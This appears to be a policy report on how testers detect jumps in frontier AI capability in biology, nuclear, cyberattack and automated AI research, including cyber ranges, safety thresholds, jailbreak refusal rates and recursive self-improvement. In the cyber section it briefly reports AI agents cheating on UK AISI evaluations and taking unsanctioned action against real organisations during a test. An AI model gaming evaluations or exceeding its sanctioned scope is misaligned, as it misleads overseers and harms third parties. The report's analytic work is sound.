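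The other explanation is that the models were often wrong. In the DNA assembly task, they frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. In an analysis for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported that models from 2026 were more accurate.

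If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial with current models should find more uplift, because a better model can correct that advice. The accuracy of the advice doesn't show how much more, since participants would still have to carry it out, which takes practised manual skill that a model can't give them.

### How developers turn results into thresholds

Developers must make decisions from this mixed evidence because their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards at named capability levels. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to a summary in the online notes *CB Threat Models*, a model has reached CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons and mainly concerns help for people who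 already have expertise and resources.

Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. In June 2026, it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. In July, it placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2.

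Anthropic's cheaper models soon had similar abilities. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. By September, it was treating the next version, Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

When Anthropic "treats" a model as CB-1, it applies the safeguards without claiming to have proved that the model is dangerous. This is sensible when the evidence is weak, because the main effect of a false alarm is that the model refuses some harmless scientific questions.

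OpenAI's "High" level in biology is similar, covering models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first applied it to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The company said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level.

At the upper threshold, the decision depends more on judgment. *Section 2* of the same online notes says that Anthropic's framework has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026, and that Mythos Preview had already saturated many of the concrete tests.

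The wording of CB-2 has also changed, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The threshold used to be about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. A model now meets it only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold. A model could greatly help a team without being able to replace its best scientist, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems to fit that case. Officials can't use a threshold to detect jumps in capability if its meaning changes from one model to the next.

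### Why the state has to run the nuclear tests

A company can test its model's abilities in biology by hiring virologists and drawing on published research. But much of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so the company's staff may not know whether the model's answer is right, and anyone who told them would be revealing classified information. The government therefore has to write the questions and grade the answers, or run the whole test itself.

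According to the US Department of Energy's *AI* page, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. (Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The department also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government.

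The NNSA has disclosed little beyond the fact that it runs tests. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency was testing Claude, and that a memorandum from President Biden had called for such tests in classified settings. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to have their models tested for national security risks. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reported that the NNSA later tested successive Claude models on Top Secret cloud servers. Neither article gives a model's score.

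In August 2025, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* reported that Anthropic, the NNSA and the national laboratories had built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. The classifier, the most concrete result so far, was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

How useful that figure is depends on how rare worrying conversations are. If the classifier were right 96% of the time on both worrying and harmless conversations, and one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were worrying, it would flag about 400 harmless conversations for every worrying one. The classifier also only sorts what users and models write, so it doesn't measure what a model can do.

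The NNSA's limited infrastructure also prevents it from evaluating models rapidly for nuclear threats, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, which describes the agency's request for funding.

Some experts doubt that chatbots add much to this risk. WIRED quotes the argument that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. That argument is fair for governments but applies less to smaller groups, although they would still need nuclear material, which governments guard closely.

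### Trials take months and models change in weeks

The novice trial began on 26 June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results nearly eight months later, on 18 February 2026. A team of four worked on the project for more than a year. METR counted four frontier model launches during the trial and noted that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release. A developer that ran a trial like this for each model would delay every release by months.

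METR's author instead proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks between trials, and the trials would show how much real uplift a given benchmark score represents. This is a good approach, but it works only while models still get different scores on the benchmarks. If two models both get nearly everything right, a trial of the first provides little evidence about the second.

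The delay would also remain long. If each trial took eight months from start to publication, results for a model released just after one trial began could take 14 months. The author thinks later trials could be faster, and suggests that in a critical period researchers could recruit new participants continuously as models come out.

The proposal also depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release, which a company can't do once it has published the weights. Beam, Reflection AI's first model with published weights, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), but anyone with the weights can train it further to refuse less. A laboratory result that arrives months after the release of a model like this comes too late for the company to tighten its safeguards.

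Another gap is that a compute threshold meant for large general-purpose models could miss small, specialised ones. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively lightweight model trained on detailed genetic data can design new biological material. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used such models to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to better evidence than finding money. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. In October 2026, Britain announced a much larger effort, a laboratory with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Another trial like the novice one would cost well under 1% of that.

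### The dispute over a biological Mythos

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warns that biology could produce a shock like the one Claude Mythos caused in cybersecurity. She expects models to come close to developers' highest thresholds soon. OpenAI's highest threshold, for example, covers models that could enable "a highly dangerous novel threat vector".

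She thinks officials will find a biological warning harder to interpret than a cyber one. Cyberattacks are common, so officials can see how a new ability would lead to misuse, and companies and agencies already have ways to share what they know. Biological attacks are rare, and no such channels existed for them when she wrote. She proposes a "fusion center" where government and companies would pool information about threats.

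The Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor* says that AI may open up knowledge to people without training but doesn't yet replace a laboratory and practical experience. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or obtained biological materials on its own, but argues that AI could lower the practical barriers that have kept people with bad intentions from acting.

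In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). The company described five cases.

The reactions Wain-Hobson collected in *Anthropic Park 2* were sharply divided. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, thought the scientists could have managed without AI in every case he had seen, but that AI put such methods within reach of more people. Kristian Andersen, another scientist, described the work as basic research. Kevin Esvelt of MIT saw no sign of an imminent attack but was very worried about AI that speeds up advanced biology. Wain-Hobson objected to the milder readings because the users in all five cases had tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards.

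The novice trial can't settle this argument, because the people Anthropic blocked were scientists. A trial of how much AI helps experts would be more relevant, but METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and success at original research is difficult to define.

The trial also didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, since the researchers gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory. An attacker would have to find the equipment and supplies first, and governments can make that harder. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and others signed an open letter asking Congress for stricter legal controls on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Unlike capability tests, controls on materials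 can stop an attacker even if nobody has noticed a jump in AI capability. They offer less protection against a state programme or a scientist who already has the necessary equipment and supplies.

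## Testing for cyberattack capability

Testers can measure a jump in cyberattack capability more directly than one in biology, because they can let the model attempt the dangerous task itself on a practice network. The network behaves much like a real one, and breaking into it hurts nobody as long as the model stays inside. Testers don't have to recruit volunteers or find a harmless substitute for a weapon.

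A computer can also check the result. In a common kind of test called a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a string of text in a system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. A program then compares the model's answer with the hidden string. Biology has no check this simple. UK AISI used a real laboratory to test how much AI helps non-experts, and found that it made them almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

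Cyber tests are cheap to repeat. On UK AISI's hardest test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A dozen runs would cost about $2,000, compared with $1.9 million for the biology trial with 153 novices. Testers can do the runs in parallel and have results in days.

Checking for the right string doesn't show how the model got it. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These tests also measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps a person ("uplift"). A model that fails them might still be very useful to a skilled hacker.

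Testing has also become riskier. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

### How UK AISI measures a cyber time horizon

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI applies the time-horizon method to a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks. Experts estimated how long the others would take, and their estimates may be too high or too low.

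UK AISI has each model attempt the tasks and uses the model's success rates to estimate the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time horizon was 16 minutes. Like METR, UK AISI estimates uncertainty by resampling tasks and attempts. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of models that were the best of their time to estimate the doubling time.

UK AISI gives each attempt a deliberately small budget of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. A fixed budget also keeps old and new results comparable, but the results understate what the models can do.

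The cap may also distort the trend. AISI says recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so a small fixed budget probably makes progress look slower than it is. Later work by UK AISI found that raising the cap changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

### Faster than both trends

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about 5.9-fold growth per year.

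When AISI left out any single model, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one unusual model didn't cause this change. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. The November estimate is less reliable than the February one because it rested on even fewer models.

Then UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the two models were well above both trends. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth without the token cap.

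By a rough calculation, this was well ahead of the trend. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would reach eight hours in about 23 months, in August 2027. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line. But even if the line was four times higher then, it would not have reached eight hours until late 2026, and Mythos Preview came out in April 2026.

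UK AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The evidence supported that caution. Strong results from two companies are unlikely to be explained by one unusual model, but the institute published them within weeks of each other, and two results so close together provide almost no evidence about the rate of improvement. The models had also completed nearly all the tasks in the suite, so the upper error bars on their time horizons were very wide.

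Some people doubted that Mythos was a leap. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The matching scores don't count against a jump, because both models were above the trend. Whether anyone misused the model depends on safeguards, attackers and luck as well as its capability.

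### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. It reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

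Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway, so counting only completed attacks would make this look like a leap from nothing. Mythos Preview's results were also uneven. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6.

UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial systems, provides stronger evidence. The earlier version had never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

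AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release, so a system that tests each model only once could miss such a jump.

### What an undefended network leaves out

The Last Ones range had no security staff watching for intruders and little of the software that companies use to stop them, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

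Defenders matter a great deal in a long attack because they have many chances to notice it. If they had an independent 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps, an attacker who made no mistakes would get through only 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 10% chance at each step, this falls to 3%.

Avoiding detection is a separate skill that may not improve along with other cyberattack skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, while the rate on evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

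### Zero Energy

UK AISI's newest public result comes from a harder range, "Zero Energy", which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted route through it. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design.

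The models received an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short one other run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many news reports led with these figures, but the model's median run took almost three times as long. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model did the same work in 36% of the time for 39% of the money.

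UK AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but its first test proved the prediction wrong. The result was a jump at least relative to that forecast, which came from the people best placed to make it.

Part of the surprise may have come from a configuration error, though. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, although the models still had no login credentials. The range they completed was therefore easier than the one the institute had made its prediction about. The error doesn't explain the gap between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one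 inside.

The test was artificial in other ways, according to the institute's caveats, which Help Net Security lists. The developer's safeguards were off. Automated protection was running, but there was no security team, and one standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

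Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved the models' results, which UK AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems a fair summary. The result is better evidence about an organisation with ordinary security and nobody monitoring for attacks than about a bank with a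 round-the-clock security team.

In May, UK AISI said it was too early to tell whether there was a new trend. In December, it called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. The models released since Mythos Preview make a one-off break much less plausible. But a range like Zero Energy, which one model always fails and the next always solves, can't be used to calculate a doubling time. It shows that the capability needed to solve it lies somewhere between the two models' levels, but not how far the better model exceeds it.

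### OpenAI's levels: High and Critical

OpenAI uses this kind of evidence to rate models under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

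OpenAI classifies a model's cyberattack capability as Critical if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. In September, it rated the model Critical, about seven months after its first High rating. GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed at High.

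UK AISI's results fit these ratings well. The two Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, given only a goal, while the model that OpenAI had rated High never solved it. The institute's researchers said their findings supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Whether the model meets the definition therefore depends partly on what OpenAI counts as "hardened".

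OpenAI also wrote the definitions and assigns the ratings, while outside testers can only supply evidence. In this case the company chose the more serious rating three months before UK AISI published its supporting result. A company under more commercial pressure could read the same wording less strictly, or change the wording, as Anthropic did with its upper threshold for biological weapons.

The levels are also too coarse to show most jumps. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same rating, although GPT-5.5, which came out between them, was far above UK AISI's trend. Critical is the top level, so once a model reaches it, no later model can be rated higher, however much better it is.

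The ratings affect who can use a model's abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited group of organisations. OpenAI says that in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone who made eight attempts would still have about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk, which should make repeated attempts harder.

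OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a good answer to concerns about what an ordinary user can do today, but it doesn't address theft of the model or the developer's internal use.

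### When open models catch up

Safeguards of this kind also don't restrict models with published weights, which anyone can download and modify. UK AISI tracks how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

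The American and British institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, that month. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that one of their measures, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

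About six weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark can't detect another jump at the frontier, though it can still show how quickly open models are catching up. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) had described this problem in July, weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards.

The lag gives governments a rough date to plan for. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, similar open-weight models would come out between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects them in 2027. He advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

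## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could speed up progress in every field at once, while a hacking or virology test covers only one. It also begins with internal use, so outsiders may notice nothing until a much better model comes out.

The worry is that better models will do better research and so produce still better models, a feedback loop often called recursive self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this could compress years of progress into months. Their co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

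Their calculation begins at the point where AI does all the research. From then on, the research workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Here λ describes how much extra progress additional researchers produce, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1. Average estimates from three areas of AI research are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

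These estimates are shaky. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may make the ratio look too high. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Officials can doubt the 17-month figure and still want to know how close companies are to the starting point.

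### Code, tasks and experiments

The easiest figure to find is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, this rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% of approved code in May 2026. Productivity has probably risen much less. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

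Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes 40% of their time and AI makes it instant, they can do at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as much work. And a share already above 80% can't rise much further, even if AI capability jumps.

Another indicator is the length of the research tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the best systems now handle AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. OpenAI used a similar measure in September 2026, when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

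OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The claim therefore describes the kind of task OpenAI can delegate, but officials can't determine from it how much of the company's research consists of such tasks.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's figures on real research tasks as flat. He and OpenAI could both be right, since a company can reach a milestone while progress beyond it is slow.

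Real research also differs from most test tasks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators and discuss the weaknesses of each. They point out that real projects have vague goals, take longer and need coordination with other projects. They also note that most existing tests cover software engineering and neglect the choice of what to study.

There is some evidence about open-ended work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an AI safety problem. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The result is impressive, but it comes from one problem and a comparison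 with only two people.

Counting the experiments that agents run would measure research activity more directly, but an agent can run thousands of small experiments from which nobody learns anything. The Institute for Progress suggests comparing how much computing power is used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments. This is a better measure because a company is unlikely to use much computing power on an experiment it thinks is pointless. Companies would still have to decide who designed an experiment that a person suggested and an agent then rewrote.

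### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that estimates the share of all its AI research that Claude "leads". Chan, Winter and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. (Chan, Winter and colleagues give 1% for March.) The company noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

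The rise is too large to be noise in the ratings, but it's hard to say what it means for the speed of research. Suppose staff still lead 100 projects, and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share would be 35/135, or 26%, even though staff were leading as much research as before. If Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100 projects, its share would be the same, but staff would have time for other work.

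The share of research done by AI can also rise only slightly while the pace of research rises a lot. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress but barely change the measured share.

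### How much faster do staff work?

Companies can ask their researchers how much AI speeds them up. Such surveys are cheap, but the answers are subjective. People may overrate a tool when it is new, or underrate it once they are used to it.

Turning the answers into an estimate of overall progress is harder still. Anthropic needs such an estimate because its safety framework sets a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The company has found no evidence that AI has caused a sustained doubling of that pace. In its assessment of Claude Mythos, it estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

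Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both the fourfold gain in its title and the conversion from productivity to research progress. Ten times that gain would be 40-fold, but Redwood's author thinks speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough to double progress. So if the fourfold figure is right, Anthropic was either far from its threshold or most of the way there, depending on which conversion is correct.

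Much of this disagreement is about how far computing power limits research. Making researchers think and code faster won't help much if they spend most of their time waiting for large experiments to finish, but it will help a great deal if they can learn what they need from small ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed and that companies would have to release more data to settle it.

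### The pace of progress itself

Measuring how fast models improve avoids the conversion problem, but the result depends on where analysts place the break in the trend. Anthropic placed it at Claude Opus 4.5 and found that growth on its version of the Epoch index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold, as Forecasting AI Futures reported. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that growth rose 4.28-fold.

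The pace of progress also doesn't show its cause, since a company can speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. This can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while the number is still below 1. An official who watches only the pace could therefore miss the start of the process or raise a false alarm.

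No known independent series tracked research automation in October 2026. Epoch AI publishes an independent series on capability, but the series doesn't measure how much of the research is done by AI. METR's November report from inside Anthropic partly fills the gap. Its 1.9-fold estimate is close to a doubling, but it is relative to Anthropic's own recent pace. The company's threshold is relative to progress in 2018–2024 and requires AI to be the cause. The report also covers only one company, so officials can't use it to follow the industry.

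### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham works at METR, which helped fund the paper.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train an equally capable model. Two feedback loops affect how quickly it improves. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. The acceleration sustains itself if

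a + (b × c) > 1

The letters a, b and c stand for elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Here, a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability.

With made-up values of 0.5 for a, 1 for b and 0.4 for c, the total is 0.9, and progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or computing power. If b rises to 1.5 because AI has become more useful in research, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates by itself. The acceleration might not last, since b could fall again if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments.

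From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each additional point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents launched is 9%.

The gap between 9% and 15% a point widens over time because the gains compound. Over 15 points, about a year of progress on the recent trend, productivity would grow 3.6-fold at 9% a point and 8.1-fold at 15%. But the 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the same weakness as the staff surveys. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

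This finding is compatible with the 17-month calculation, which describes what might happen after full automation. It also fits METR's 1.9-fold estimate, because a company can accelerate even if the loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration. A better answer would require data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

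### What governments are advised to collect

The evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and CSET calls those releases patchy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. State laws in California and New York cover some risks from internal use but don't require figures on research automation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add confidential reports on the risks of internal use.

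Four sets of proposals from 2026 would give officials more information. One set is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of its text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

| Proposal | Who would report | What | How often | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
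| Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March | Companies, with outside groups estimating some figures | 14 indicators. For governments, mainly computing use, spending, AI's role in major decisions, and attempts by AI to subvert research | No overall schedule | Governments, in confidence, possibly as industry totals |
| Sarma and colleagues, April | Companies and independent trackers | Several early indicators, including task length, private benchmarks and researchers' views | In real time, because annual assessments may be too slow | Left open, but in formats that companies could share |
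| Institute for Progress, August | Companies and industry bodies, voluntarily | Five categories, from general capabilities to the use of AI in each company's research | No schedule | The public, with some sensitive details for the US government only |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues, September | Companies, under a possible legal duty | Signs that an intelligence explosion is likely or has begun, and how well people oversee the research | No schedule | Governments and outside auditors |

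The main disagreement is over whether the law should require companies to disclose figures on capabilities and research automation. The Institute for Progress opposes such a requirement. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave. For the rest, it hopes employees will press their companies to return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training.

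Published figures, unlike confidential reports to a government, would let independent researchers check the companies' conclusions. But the institute says that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. A company whose figures are embarrassing or might attract regulation has the most reason to withhold them. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such measures unilaterally, and suggest industry commitments or government-arranged agreements.

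Chan, Winter and colleagues would place the strongest duties on companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of it. They also suggest that outside evaluators test models before internal use, or work inside the companies. This would help with verification, since a company could understate how much of its AI research is automated for fear of government intervention.

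### Can a duty bind before there is a measure?

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI, and that private assessors certified by CAISI check them periodically. CAISI would first have to develop the measurements with the developers and others.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of that proposal, Khan (2026) objects that the measurement should come first. She argues that an obligation to monitor something the field can't define "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists". She also worries that if CAISI relies on the companies' expertise and data to write the definition, the companies could shape the standard by which it judges them.

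Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Measured by code, Anthropic passed 50% some time ago, but on its own index it was about halfway to that threshold in August. A company whose legal duty began at 50% would choose the second measure.

The reply to Khan is that companies can report raw figures before anyone agrees on a threshold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues identify several that need little new work. One is the share of research spending that goes on computing power:

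computing costs for research / total research spending

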